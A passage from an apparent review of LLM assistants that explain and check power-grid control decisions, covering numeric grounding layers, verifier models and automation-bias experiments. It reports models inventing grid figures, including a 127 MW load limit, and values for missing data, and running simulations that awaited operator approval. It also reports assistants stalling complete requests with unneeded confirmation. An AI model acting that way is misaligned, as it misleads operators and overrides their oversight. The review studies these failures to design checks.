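An assistant could at least warn the operator when an attribution is unreliable. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) describes a system that passes two reliability scores to the language model along with the attributions. Unlike XRL-LLM, which Bui also worked on, this system explains predictions instead of control actions. One of its neural networks detects power-system faults from three currents and three voltages, and another predicts a building's energy use.

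The first reliability score, fidelity, measures how closely the attributions add up to the network's output:

fidelity = 1 − (average squared gap between the output and the sum) / (variance of the output),

where the sum includes the output for typical inputs. Fidelity was 1.00 for the fault detector and 0.998 for the building model. These scores sound impressive, but Shapley values add up to the output by design, so fidelity mainly checks that the estimate preserved that property. In the capacitor example, giving all 70 points to bus A and none to bus B would also have perfect fidelity, even though B's real share is 30.

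Stability, the other score, measures how little the attributions change when the inputs change slightly. It was 0.998 for the fault detector but 0.719 for the building model, where a small change in a building's data shifted the attributions by about 28% of their usual size. A language model could therefore give noticeably different reasons for two nearly identical buildings. When the researchers replaced the building network with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, stability rose to 0.982.

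The printed instructions to the language model are to give the main findings, the most important inputs and any potential issues. They include nothing about reporting low stability or softening the wording because of it. Nanduri and colleagues don't report scoring the generated text or testing it with readers, so the paper can't show whether passing on the scores makes confident errors less common.

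The paper itself misreads one set of attributions. In a case that the fault detector got wrong, the output for typical inputs is 0.445 and the contributions are −0.21, +0.11, −0.11, −0.10, −0.07 and −0.07. These bring the output to about zero, which means "no fault", so they reproduce the network's decision almost exactly. But the text claims that the contributions seemed to point towards a fault, and treats the case as an example of attributions failing to reproduce the decision. Someone reading only the text would misunderstand both the network and the method, even though the paper reports all the numbers.

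### Describing a path through a decision tree

An older approach replaces the controller with something easier to describe. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, recorded an agent's actions in many situations and fitted a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests, to imitate it. To explain an action, their software finds the tree's path for the current situation and gives the tests along it to GPT-4. For a grid controller, the path might be "voltage at bus A below 0.96, capacitor off", which leads to "switch on the capacitor".

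They tried this on a simulated search-and-rescue mission, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. Thirty-two people each compared explanations of ten actions and chose the ones they found more helpful. The participants preferred GPT-4's explanations to template sentences built from the same paths, and they didn't prefer a human expert's explanations to GPT-4's. In a follow-up with five people, asking GPT-4 further questions helped mainly when the agent behaved unexpectedly. These are real human evaluations, which XRL-LLM lacks, but people can find an explanation helpful and still misunderstand the agent.

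The longer version, *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), has a stronger test because the researchers knew each agent's strategy. Some agents explored every room before clearing rubble or rescuing anyone, while others did these jobs as soon as they could. The researchers picked moments when both strategies would lead to the same move and checked whether GPT-4 could identify the strategy behind it. With the decision path, GPT-4 correctly identified the exploring strategy in 18 of 20 explanations. Without it, GPT-4 got none of the 20 right, even when it had examples of the agent's earlier actions. But for the agents that acted immediately, it identified the strategy 14 times out of 20 with no information about their behaviour.

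The researchers concluded that GPT-4 tends to assume that an agent will pursue its task directly. A language model given only the log of a switching action could similarly assume that the controller was relieving an overload.

Even with the decision path, GPT-4 named the specific goal in only 5 of 20 explanations when an exploring agent was heading for a goal several moves away. Lay participants struggled to spot invented facts.

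The tree is also only an approximation of the agent, as Zhang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The shorter paper doesn't report how often the tree and the agent chose the same action. Even if they always did, they could do so for different reasons. The tree might switch on the capacitor because of low voltage at bus A, while the agent responds to low voltage at bus B, which almost always occurs at the same time. The explanation would seem right until the two voltages diverged.

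GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer models may rely less on assumptions. The test would still be useful for grids. Researchers could write a controller that switches only when voltage is low, run it during an overload, and count how often the assistant gives the overload as the reason for switching.

### Asking what another action would have done

Operators may also want to know why the controller didn't do something else. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers such questions by choosing and running an explanation tool. The system can calculate Shapley values, show which future rewards the controller expects from an action, or simulate a different action and compare the results. The controller in the tests manages water levels in four connected tanks, not a power grid.

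A language model first has to choose the right tool for each question. On 90 sample questions, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples and 96.6% of the time without them. The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, chose correctly 88.7% of the time with examples and 85.0% without. GPT-4.1 also filled in the tools' settings correctly every time. These are good results for routing, but a question sent to the wrong tool could still get a fluent answer to something the operator didn't ask.

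In some questions, the user proposes a new control rule, such as simply turning the pumps on and off. One language model then writes the code, another checks whether it does what the user asked, and a third suggests repairs if it fails. The team tested ten such questions seven times each, with up to ten attempts per question. The repair step reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the system often kept repeating the same error. Sometimes the code ran but followed a different rule from the one requested. This is the more dangerous failure, because the simulation would then produce a clear answer about the wrong rule.

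Kim and colleagues judged the final explanations themselves from examples, and report no error rate or user study. In one example, the water level in a tank briefly moves the wrong way, and the user asks what would have happened if the controller had done the opposite. In the simulation, this would have reduced the problem in that tank but made it worse in another, and the language model's explanation is that the tanks are connected.

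A grid operator can check this kind of answer by running another simulation, which is an advantage over a list of influences. But the answer still doesn't show why the controller acted as it did. If an assistant writes "The controller avoided this action because it would have overloaded line B", it presents a correct prediction as the controller's reason, without evidence that it was.

### A language model in the controller's place

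In *Toward An Explainable Electric Power Grid Operation Assistant Using Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at MIT, Ravichandran (2025) has the language model choose the grid actions as well as explain them. He built several versions, with and without access to software tools, and tested them on Learn to Run a Power Network, the simulation used in RTE's competitions. The scenarios covered steady operation and cascading failures, in which the loss of one line overloads others.

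The language models did better in scenarios that required exploring different actions, and struggled in steady operation. They also had trouble working with the tools and the simulator. Limited computing power restricted the choice of model and the length of the scenarios, so the results are weak evidence of what a leading model could do now.

The difficulty with steady operation matters because a control room spends most of its time in that state, when the right action is often to do nothing. A language model that keeps acting unnecessarily could control the grid worse than a simple program, while its explanations make each action sound sensible. As with Grid-Agent, a score for keeping the grid running would not show whether an explanation is false.

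## Trials of checks on the numbers an assistant reports

A trained controller doesn't record why it takes a switching action, so an assistant's stated reason is hard to check. Numbers are easier to check because software can compare them with the correct values in the log or solver. Several teams have built such comparisons into grid assistants, and others have tested them on research papers, investment memos and security reports. These checks are good at stopping invented numbers, but an assistant can still report a genuine value that doesn't answer the question asked.

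### A 3.9 MW limit reported as 127 MW

In *Grid-Mind*, Mohamed Shamseldein of Ain Shams University in Cairo describes an assistant for studying whether a new power plant or large customer can connect to a grid. During development, the language model DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the largest load that bus 14 of the standard 118-bus network could take. It answered about 127 MW without calling Grid-Mind's tool for calculating this limit. The model's figure was about 33 times the tool's result of 3.9 MW.

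The tool searches a range by repeatedly halving it. It runs a full study at the midpoint, keeps the lower half if the study finds a violation and the upper half if it doesn't, and stops once the range is narrower than 1 MW. For a range of 0 to 500 MW, that takes nine halvings and leaves steps of 500/2⁹, or 0.98 MW. The verified limit of 3.9 MW equals four of these steps, so if Shamseldein searched that range, the true limit could be anywhere from 3.9 to 4.9 MW. That error is tiny compared with the model's.

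Shamseldein added three defences:

- *Instructions.* The prompt forbids the model to give a figure for a piece of grid equipment unless a simulation tool produced it in the same conversation or it is a well-known published standard.
- *Routing.* Ordinary software looks for questions about capacity, such as "max capacity at bus 14", and sends them straight to the search tool. The model has no say in the matter.
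- *Scan.* After the model has written its answer, software looks for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If it finds one and no calculation tool ran during that turn, it adds a warning that the user should request a simulation.

The routing applies even if the model does not follow its instructions, but it covers only questions about capacity. A question about how heavily loaded a line is would still go to the model.

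The scan covers more questions, but invented numbers can easily get past it. If the model runs a power flow for the current grid and then guesses that bus 14 could take another 127 MW, no warning appears, because a calculation tool has run. If the model instead recalls the correct 3.9 MW from an earlier study without running a tool, the scan will probably add a warning anyway. When the scan does catch an invented number, it adds a warning but leaves the number on the screen.

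Shamseldein tested the system with the routing and the scan switched off, then with both on. DeepSeek-R1 answered eight capacity questions in each condition. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, answered eight capacity questions and two others. Neither model produced an invented number in either condition, because both called the search tool every time without being forced to. The trial therefore didn't show the routing or the scan catching anything.

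The instructions may have been enough on their own, since they stayed in place throughout, or the 127 MW answer may have been a rare event. Eight questions are too few to tell, because zero errors in eight is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 31% (the one-sided 95% limit). Grid-Mind's own scan also counted the invented numbers, so it could have missed one in an unusual phrase. The clearest measured benefit was speed, as DeepSeek-R1's average time fell from 94 seconds to 28, presumably because the software no longer waited for the model to decide what to do. Shamseldein accepts that the test doesn't show how well the defences would work against harder wording.

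### Labels in place of numbers

Mylonas and colleagues close most of these gaps in their Greek digital twin by not letting the model write numbers at all. Their software turns each result into a labelled fact, which ties a value to the quantity it measures, its unit, its time and the tool that produced it. In an invented example, an operator asks when demand peaked yesterday. The software retrieves the hourly measurements, finds the highest and the lowest, and gives the model two facts:

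- F1: maximum total load, 7,310 MW, 19:00
- F2: minimum total load, 4,120 MW, 04:00

The model writes "Demand peaked at F1", and the software replaces the label with the value. If the model writes "7,310 MW" itself, or cites a label that doesn't exist, the software withholds the whole answer and shows a plain list of the latest results instead. Each delivered answer ends with a list of the facts it cites and a line giving the tool and inputs that produced them.

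This rule is simple to enforce because it rejects any number the model writes, whether correctly copied or invented. The software only has to detect a number, without checking whether "7,310" is right or finding which of several thousand stored values it should match.

The layer also handles some of the cases where missing results would make a summary too certain. If the power flow has no solution, the software reports the assessment as unavailable rather than as zero violations. In the earlier switching example, it would not have counted the two unsolved cases as safe. If a request covers a period with fewer than half of its expected measurements, a message about incomplete data replaces the answer. The checks take 12 to 16 milliseconds, compared with about two seconds for the language model.

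### What happened without the layer

Mylonas and colleagues tested the assistant on 118 tasks, three times each, and compared every number in its answers with the stored results. All 199 answers from the full system had grounded numbers. When they removed the whole layer, gave the same model the raw results and told it to answer directly, only 107 of 273 answers (39%) had grounded numbers.

The 199 out of 199 result is close to guaranteed because the software inserts the values, but it is good evidence that the software works as designed. The 107 out of 273 result is more informative about the model. Without the layer, the model still chose the right tool and inputs in 177 of 186 ordinary requests, compared with 180 for the full system, so it usually had the right data. But it had to read through raw output to find values such as a day's maximum, and the software cut off each result at 12,000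 characters. The model gave unsupported numbers in 94 of those 186 runs.

The number of answers rose from 199 to 273 partly because the model stopped abstaining. In 30 runs, the operator asked for measurements that did not exist. The full system is built to report that the data are missing, but without the layer the model invented values in all 30. Another 33 unsupported answers came from simulations that should have waited for the operator's approval.

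The main model, Mistral-Nemo, has 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The team also ran the full system with three larger models, of up to 35 billion parameters, and the numbers in all 796 answers from the four models were grounded. But they removed the layer only for Mistral-Nemo. A leading model would probably read raw results much more accurately, so the 39% shouldn't be taken as the usual rate for an unprotected assistant.

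A third version kept the layer but replaced the language model with a simple program that matches requests to tools by fixed rules. All its answers were grounded too. It completed 144 of the 186 ordinary requests, compared with 172 for the full system, and failed mainly on requests that needed two tools in a row. The language model allowed the system to handle more requests, but the accuracy of the numbers didn't depend on it.

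### Removing two parts of the layer

The researchers also switched off the layer's summarising and validation stages, separately and together. The summarising stage reduces raw results to facts such as the maximum and the number of violations, and the validation stage withholds answers that break the label rule. They ran each of 44 tasks with numerical answers three times, so every count in the table is out of 132.

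| Summarising | Validation | Drafts that broke the label rule | Drafts with unsupported numbers | Delivered answers with grounded numbers | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2 | 1 | 132 | 119 |
| Off | On | 60 | 9 | 132 | 113 |
| On | Off | 2 | 1 | 131 | 120 |
| Off | Off | 60 | 9 | 123 | 106 |

With both stages off, unsupported numbers reached the operator in 9 of 132 runs (7%), compared with 94 of 186 (51%) with the whole layer removed. One likely reason for the lower rate is that this test left the labels in place. The prompt still included the instruction to cite facts by label, and 72 of the 132 drafts did so even without summaries. A draft that contains only labels has no number for the model to get wrong. In the first comparison, the model had no labels and had to write every number itself.

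The labels may not explain the whole gap. Only 9 of the 60 drafts that broke the rule (15%) contained an unsupported number, still much lower than 51%. Besides removing the labels, the first comparison removed the limits on which tools could run and how often, changed the prompt, and included other kinds of task. Mylonas and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the package as a whole. They didn't test removing only the labels, so the study can't show how much of the gap is due to them.

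The summarising stage kept more bad numbers out of the drafts than the validation stage did. With summaries, the model wrote only one unsupported number in 132 runs, so there was almost nothing for the validation stage to catch. A designer who can calculate the likely answers in advance should do that first and use validation for any errors that remain.

### Grounded answers to the wrong question

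In a longer run of the full system, with five repetitions, 310 runs were ordinary requests. In 11 of them (3.5%), the model asked for the wrong thing:

| Error | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong series | 5 | Forecast of generation instead of demand, or solar instead of wind |
| Wrong hour | 3 | A simulation of the neighbouring hour |
| Wrong date | 2 | A period starting on the neighbouring day |
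| Wrong count | 1 | The default number of notifications instead of the latest three |

In all 11 answers, every number came from a real measurement or calculation and had the correct unit and source, so the validation stage had nothing to reject.

Suppose an operator asks for tomorrow's highest demand, and the model retrieves the generation forecast instead. The text reads "Demand should peak at 6,900 MW", while the list below it gives "day-ahead generation forecast, maximum, 6,900 MW". If the country will be importing 800 MW at that hour, demand will be about 7,700 MW. The error is hard to notice because the two labels sound alike and the figure is plausible for either. A wrong hour is even harder to notice if the operator has several simulations open, because the only clue is a time in the source line.

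Mylonas and colleagues describe these errors as checkable rather than silent because the answer shows the label, the time and the inputs. This is an advantage over an assistant that gives only a sentence, but the operator still has to compare the label with the question. The team plans a control-room experiment to find out whether operators do this. They also propose a list of easily confused series, which the software would use to prompt the operator to choose the one they meant. This would help with confusion between wind and solar, but not with a date that is off by a day.

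The 3.5% figure is rough. The suite repeats each task five times with the model's randomness turned off, so the 11 errors may come from only a few requests. The tasks also come from templates, and only 87 of the 118 have distinct wording. Operators who abbreviate or refer back to "the same hour as before" could easily cause more errors of this kind.

A number can also be grounded in a poor model of the grid. To simulate a given hour, the Greek twin divides the country's measured total demand equally among its 20 load points, so a large city gets the same demand as a small town. The solver then correctly calculates the voltages for that unrealistic distribution. The assistant's source line would show where a voltage came from, but not that the twin had divided demand equally.

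The model still writes the text around the numbers. It might write "Line B is comfortably within its limit at F3", and the software would replace F3 with 98%, which is the correct figure but too close to the limit to be called comfortable. A sentence such as "The switching relieved the overload without side effects" contains no number, so the validation stage would accept it even if it were false. The false reasons and omissions in the earlier switching example could get past the validation stage in the same way.

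### A rule for when to report a number

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, the 2026 tutorial, sets out a general rule that an assistant should report a numerical result only if a trusted tool produced it and it then passed an explicit check. If the check fails, the assistant should report the failure and its cause instead of a number. The tutorial calls this "safe failure" and proposes measuring how often an assistant abstains when its results fail the check.

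For the text itself, the tutorial defines faithfulness more narrowly than this reference does, as the share of reported numbers that match the tool's values:

Faith = (1/K) × Σ 1[|r_k − z_k| ≤ ε_k].

K is the number of figures in the text, r_k is a reported figure, z_k is the tool's value for it, and ε_k is the permitted difference. The bracket equals 1 if r_k is within ε_k of z_k and 0 otherwise. Suggested tolerances include 0.001 per unit for voltages and 1% for line flows. A summary that gives three voltages, two correct and one off by 0.02 per unit, scores 2/3.

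The formula works only if each figure in the text is paired with the correct tool value. If the software looks for any tool value within the tolerance, a summary that gives line B's flow as line A's will pass. Labels solve this problem in the Greek twin because they fix the pairing before the model writes anything.

The rule is also awkward to apply when the grid has a problem. The tutorial's checks include operating limits as well as physical consistency, so a power flow with an overvoltage would fail them. Read literally, the rule would then require the assistant to withhold the numbers, when an operator needs to know exactly which voltage is too high. In the tutorial's own example, however, the assistant PFAgent finds three voltages above the limit on a 14-bus network and reports all three. Under a sensible version of the rule, the assistant would withhold results when the solver has failed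 or the power doesn't balance, and report violations of operating limits as findings.

The tutorial compares PFAgent, which runs its power flows in the pandapower program, with language models that have to write out the whole solution themselves. The researchers randomly varied the demand and generator settings of each standard network 40 times, so that the models couldn't rely on memorised solutions. The table gives the average error in the power flow on each line, in MW.

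| Network | Claude Opus 4.7 alone | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.5 alone | PFAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 5.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 0.003 |
| 30 buses | 10.9 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 0.002 |
| 57 buses | 31.1 | 31.8 | 40.6 | 0.002 |
| 118 buses | 67.8 | 53.7 | 98.8 | 0.002–0.003 |

PFAgent's accuracy is unsurprising because the same solver produced both its answers and the reference values, as the tutorial notes. The comparison shows that the numbers passed intact from the solver to a structured answer. It doesn't measure how often a sentence attaches a number to the wrong line.

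The models' own errors grew quickly with the size of the network, and GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on the two largest. Yet GPT-5.5's voltages on the 118-bus network were off by only 0.007 per unit on average. This is probably because generators hold the voltage at many buses close to settings that were in the model's input. An operator who checked a few voltages would find them believable and might then mistakenly trust line flows that were off by almost 100 MW.

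Software could catch errors like these without solving the power flow again. The power entering a bus must equal the power leaving it, and GPT-5.5's flows on the 118-bus network broke this rule by an average of 83 MW per bus. Another error in the tutorial can be caught with one formula. GPT-4o, an older model, correctly gave three loads a combined active power P of 900 watts and an apparent power S (the total loading) of 913.2 volt-amperes. It then gave the reactive power Q as 100 var (volt-amperes reactive). But S² = P² + Q², so Q must be √(913.2² − 900²), or about 154.7 var. Checks of this kind find numbers that can't all be true together, but they would miss a complete and consistent set of results from the wrong day.

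The tutorial's GridDebugAgent uses the solver to check its actions rather than its text. It proposes a repair for a faulty network, runs the power flow, and tries again if violations remain. It repaired 17 of 39 cases, while the same model with one attempt and no simulation repaired 3. The researchers counted a repair only when a fresh power flow found no violations, so a false claim of success couldn't raise the score. Similarly, in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 chose better generator sites after seeing solver results.

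### Tracing a number after the text is written

Many existing assistants have no labels, and a utility might want to check their summaries afterwards. The best evidence on such checks comes from outside grid control, in a study of research papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) took 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers and tried to trace each one to the agent's files.

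About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. The obvious check, searching the files for the number, accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. In a control room, this check would catch the invented 87% loading from the earlier switching example but accept the 84% that line A had carried two hours before.

The researchers built a stricter checker with no language model. It compares the words around a number with the description of each possible source, and tests nearby decoy values to see how easily a match could arise by chance. It certified 85 claims, of which human reviewers judged 78 (92%) to be traceable. Certification was therefore fairly reliable, but it covered only 23% of the claims. Among the uncertified claims, the reviewers found that 57% were traceable in one sample and 72% in the other.

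At these rates, the checker would certify 23 of the numbers in a long report containing 100, about two of them wrongly, and leave 77 for a person to check. Between 44 and 55 of those 77 would be correct, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues warn against treating an uncertified number as false. An operator with two minutes would not have time to check all 77, though a regulator with months could.

Grid summaries should be easier to check than these papers, because an agent's files can hold thousands of results in which different quantities share the same value, while a control-room log normally records the line, time and unit together. Checks could therefore perform much better on grid summaries, but nobody has yet published a test of this.

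Checking claims against evidence also leaves many of them neither confirmed nor refuted. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports checks on 77,272 claims in 1,440 memos by four AI agents. The checks verified 44% of the claims, partly verified 35%, failed to verify 7% and refuted only 1.4%. The remaining 12% fell outside the test. The average memo had 54 claims, of which less than one was refuted and about 23 were fully or partly unverified. For three of the agents, 61% to 88% of the refuted claims were wrong numbers, perhaps because numbers are the easiest to refute.

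A low refutation rate is weak evidence that a summary is accurate. A statement such as "The switching improved security" may go unrefuted only because the log contains nothing definite enough to contradict it.

*MEvince* (2026) directly measures what a verification step adds to a system that identifies the attack techniques described in reports on malicious software. In one case, a report mentioned stolen data but not how the attackers had transferred it, and the language model assigned a technique that involves a particular kind of transfer. The verification step rejected this. Over the whole test, it removed 25 wrong identifications and 3 right ones, but precision, the share of identifications that were right, rose only from 0.366 to 0.384. Most of the mistakes got through, and a utility would not notice this if it looked only at how often the rejections were correct.

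### A second model as the checker

A second language model can also check the summary against the evidence for mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this with the same claims. The language model recognised more of the traceable numbers than their checker did, so it would raise fewer false alarms, but it accepted about three times as many misattributed numbers. A model that can interpret loose wording is also more likely to take "accuracy" in the text to mean the accuracy in some nearby file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using the two together.

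The result also depends on which model does the checking. The papers came from a public benchmark in which a language model had judged whether each paper honestly reflected the agent's work. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company judge 30 of the papers under the same instructions, it passed twice as many as the original judge had. The two judges agreed on which companies' agents did better, so their verdicts weren't arbitrary. But a utility that required a second model to approve every summary would be setting a very different standard depending on which model it chose.

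*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the same difficulty in economic theory, where one model writes proofs and another looks for flaws in them. The second model raised objections that were differences in convention or demands for unnecessary generality, and a person had to sort through them. The more serious risk is a mistake that both models share. If both wrongly treat power as always flowing from higher voltage to lower, the second will approve an explanation based on that error. The paper is evidence that these problems occur, but it gives no error rates, so it does not show how often.

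The second model is more useful if it can run tests. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) describes MechSim, a system that explains the results of epidemic and supply-chain simulations. A verification agent requires each claim to follow a chain of causes in the simulator. Where possible, the system also changes one assumption, reruns the simulation and measures how much the outcome changes. If the claim lacks support, the system revises the explanation.

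A grid assistant could test the claim "The capacitor at Bus 24 restored the voltage at Bus 17" in this way, by running the power flow with the capacitor on and then off. If the voltage at Bus 17 hardly changes, the claim is wrong. This test would catch the apparent error in XRL-LLM's example, which the checks on numbers would all miss. It wouldn't show why the controller chose the capacitor.

The evidence for MechSim's explanations is limited. As with XRL-LLM, the scores came from other language models, which rated the explanations from 1 to 5. MechSim had the best score, or tied for it, in 31 of 36 comparisons with three other methods. But in the COVID-19 tests, another method scored higher on faithfulness with two of the three language models.

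### False alarms and withheld answers

Checks differ in what they do with a number they can't confirm. Grid-Mind shows it with a warning, and the Greek twin replaces the whole answer. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a system that writes research papers, keeps a register of every value its experiments produced, which the writing model can read but not change. If even one number in the abstract or results has no match in the register, the software rejects the document. Elsewhere, it replaces the unmatched number with a visible placeholder. It also compares each number only with values from the same experimental condition, which should stop some of the misattributions that a simple search accepts.

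A placeholder would suit a control room better than rejection, because an operator can read the rest of the summary and look up the missing loading on a screen. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes an even less strict method for language models that answer with numbers. The model ties each number to a stored claim, and the display marks the number as verified if it matches the claim under a stated policy, which can allow rounding. Any other number appears without the mark. This method avoids rejecting "about 7,300 MW" when the record has 7,310, but it would also leave an invented 127 MW on the screen, and the reader would have to notice the missing mark.

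Strict rules cause more false alarms when the model often fails to follow them. In the Greek test without summaries, the validation stage withheld 60 of 132 answers, although only 9 had an unsupported number. The other 51 (85%) had only broken the rule about labels. The operator still got a plain listing each time, and the assistant completed more tasks than it did with validation off (113 compared with 106). With summaries on, the validation stage withheld two answers, one of them a correct copy, and the assistant completed one fewer task than with validation off.

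In three runs of the longer test, the full system gave a true response that still counted as a failure. The model told the operator that data was unavailable without first checking. The data was missing, but the model had only guessed this, and the system had no record to support the statement.

Grid-Mind's false alarms were unnecessary questions. At first, when a request lacked a bus, a size or a type of connection, the assistant often filled in the gap itself, and it handled only 2 of 15 such requests correctly. Shamseldein tightened the software so that the assistant had to ask for the missing detail, and it then handled all 15 correctly. But in the full test with the stricter rule, it chose the right tool for only 11 of 16 requests that were already complete, mostly because it asked for confirmation it didn't need. In a small trial on eight of those complete requests, GPT-4o kept asking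 for more confirmation and never ran the study.

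## Experiments on how people rely on automated advice

Some errors, such as the wrong-source answers that Mylonas and colleagues found, pass every software check, and only the operator can notice them. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and that oversight depends on people noticing such errors. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how often people do so, mostly with cockpit monitors and process-control aids rather than chatbots.

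Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, an assistant wrongly reports that line A is overloaded, and the operator reroutes power without checking. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation didn't report it. For example, a summary leaves out a problem on line B, and the operator never looks at that line.

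### Eight simulated flights

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one of the clearest early experiments. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do.

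Over 100 events, the monitor failed to give a prompt six times when one was needed, and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right, so they could catch any mistake by looking at another part of the screen.

The table shows how many events the average student in each group handled correctly. (The unaided figure for wrong instructions is the remainder after subtracting the other rows from the total.)

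| What the monitor did, for those who had it | Events | Correct without the monitor | Correct with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a right instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the monitor also followed almost two thirds of its wrong instructions, and 23% of these students followed all six.

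The monitor still improved the total by five events, gaining about 11 on the events it handled well and losing about six on the others. But this total treats every mistake as equally serious. If a mistake caused by the monitor does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary slip, the students were better off without it. In a control room, wrongly believing that the grid is secure could easily do that much more harm than responding late to a routine alarm.

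On average, the students thought the monitor announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating it does not explain why they relied on it. Asking operators how much they trust an assistant is therefore a poor substitute for testing how they respond to a wrong answer.

Students who thought that the monitor gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors of omission (correlation −0.35) and commission (−0.44). Skitka concludes the opposite in the text, that the students who found the monitor most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in the report's table are negative. They don't show that doubt made people careful, because a student who catches more of the monitor's mistakes will also remember more of them.

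### A colleague, a reminder and a warning

An obvious remedy is to have a second person watch the screen. Skitka tested this, along with reminders and training, on another 144 students, of whom 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the display and did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other work.

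Half the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the monitor. The crews also had one of three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the monitor's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group learned that they had to. The third group also had to check, and learned about automation bias and how to avoid it.

With six opportunities for each kind of error, crews averaged 1.85 omissions and 3.25 commissions. Neither the co-pilot nor the word "Verify" made a significant difference to either kind, and the order to check didn't significantly help. Crews trained about the bias averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 for crews who had only learned that they could check. The trained crews still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the training had no effect on omissions.

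These results don't prove that reminders are useless, because with 48 crews in each group and a lot of variation between them, the test would usually have missed a reduction of half an error per crew. Still, there is good reason to expect little from a standing reminder, since it looks the same next to a true statement as next to a false one. Mylonas and colleagues' proposed question about easily confused series is more promising, because it would appear only when the operator's request was ambiguous.

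*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's results are consistent with this, since training made one kind of error less common but did not eliminate it.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

A stronger kind of training lets people experience the failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this on engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and listed the repairs. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings, each shown for ten seconds.

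All the students heard beforehand that the aid could fail. For half of them, it missed two of the ten faults during practice. The 100-minute test that followed contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

When the aid missed the tenth fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to respond before the system reached an extreme state. Among those who had seen the aid miss faults, only 18% failed to respond. By the thirteenth fault, the difference had almost disappeared (22% and 18%), presumably because the warned students had now experienced a miss too. The analysis included only 23 students, so the percentages are rough, but the first difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

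The practice didn't help students catch the wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% of them ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the function of the aid that failed and keep trusting its other functions.

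A utility that inserts errors into operator training would need to include every kind of error it wants operators to catch. An operator who has seen the assistant invent a loading figure might check every number afterwards and still accept a false reason for a switching action, or fail to notice that a line is missing from the summary.

The extra vigilance also takes effort. Students who had seen the aid miss faults looked up about 19 readings a minute while nothing appeared to be wrong, compared with 14 for the others. An operator would have to fit about a third more checking in among phone calls and alarms. The practice and the test took place on the same day, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through several months of correct advice.

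### Checking the readings and still getting it wrong

The computer recorded which readings each student opened. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the nine earlier faults, compared with 49% for students who missed it. This suggests that most commission errors come from not checking. But about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading needed to recognise that the diagnosis was wrong.

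*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) distinguishes three ways in which people come to follow wrong advice. Suppose an assistant writes that line B is comfortably within its limit, but the control-room screen shows it at 98% of that limit. The operator may not look at the screen, may notice the 98% but decide that the assistant is probably right and the meter wrong, or may look at the 98% without taking it in, which the paper calls "looking-but-not-seeing".

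A link from the summary to the measurement makes the measurement easier to check, but it helps much less when the operator distrusts the meter, or expects a safe value and so fails to register the actual one. In those cases, software that compares the word "comfortably" in the summary with the measured 98% and flags the conflict would probably work better.

Designers could also limit the assistant to describing the situation and leave the recommendation to the operator. Manzey and colleagues summarise a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder that compared these options for pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong the pilots did worse than with no aid, and worst with the aid that recommended a response.

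Manzey and colleagues gave engineering students either no aid or one of three: one that only diagnosed faults, one that also recommended repairs, and one that also carried out the repairs once the student had agreed. More automation improved performance and reduced workload. Automation bias appeared with all three aids and didn't depend on how much the aid did, so the experiments don't support limiting an assistant to reporting as a way to reduce that bias.

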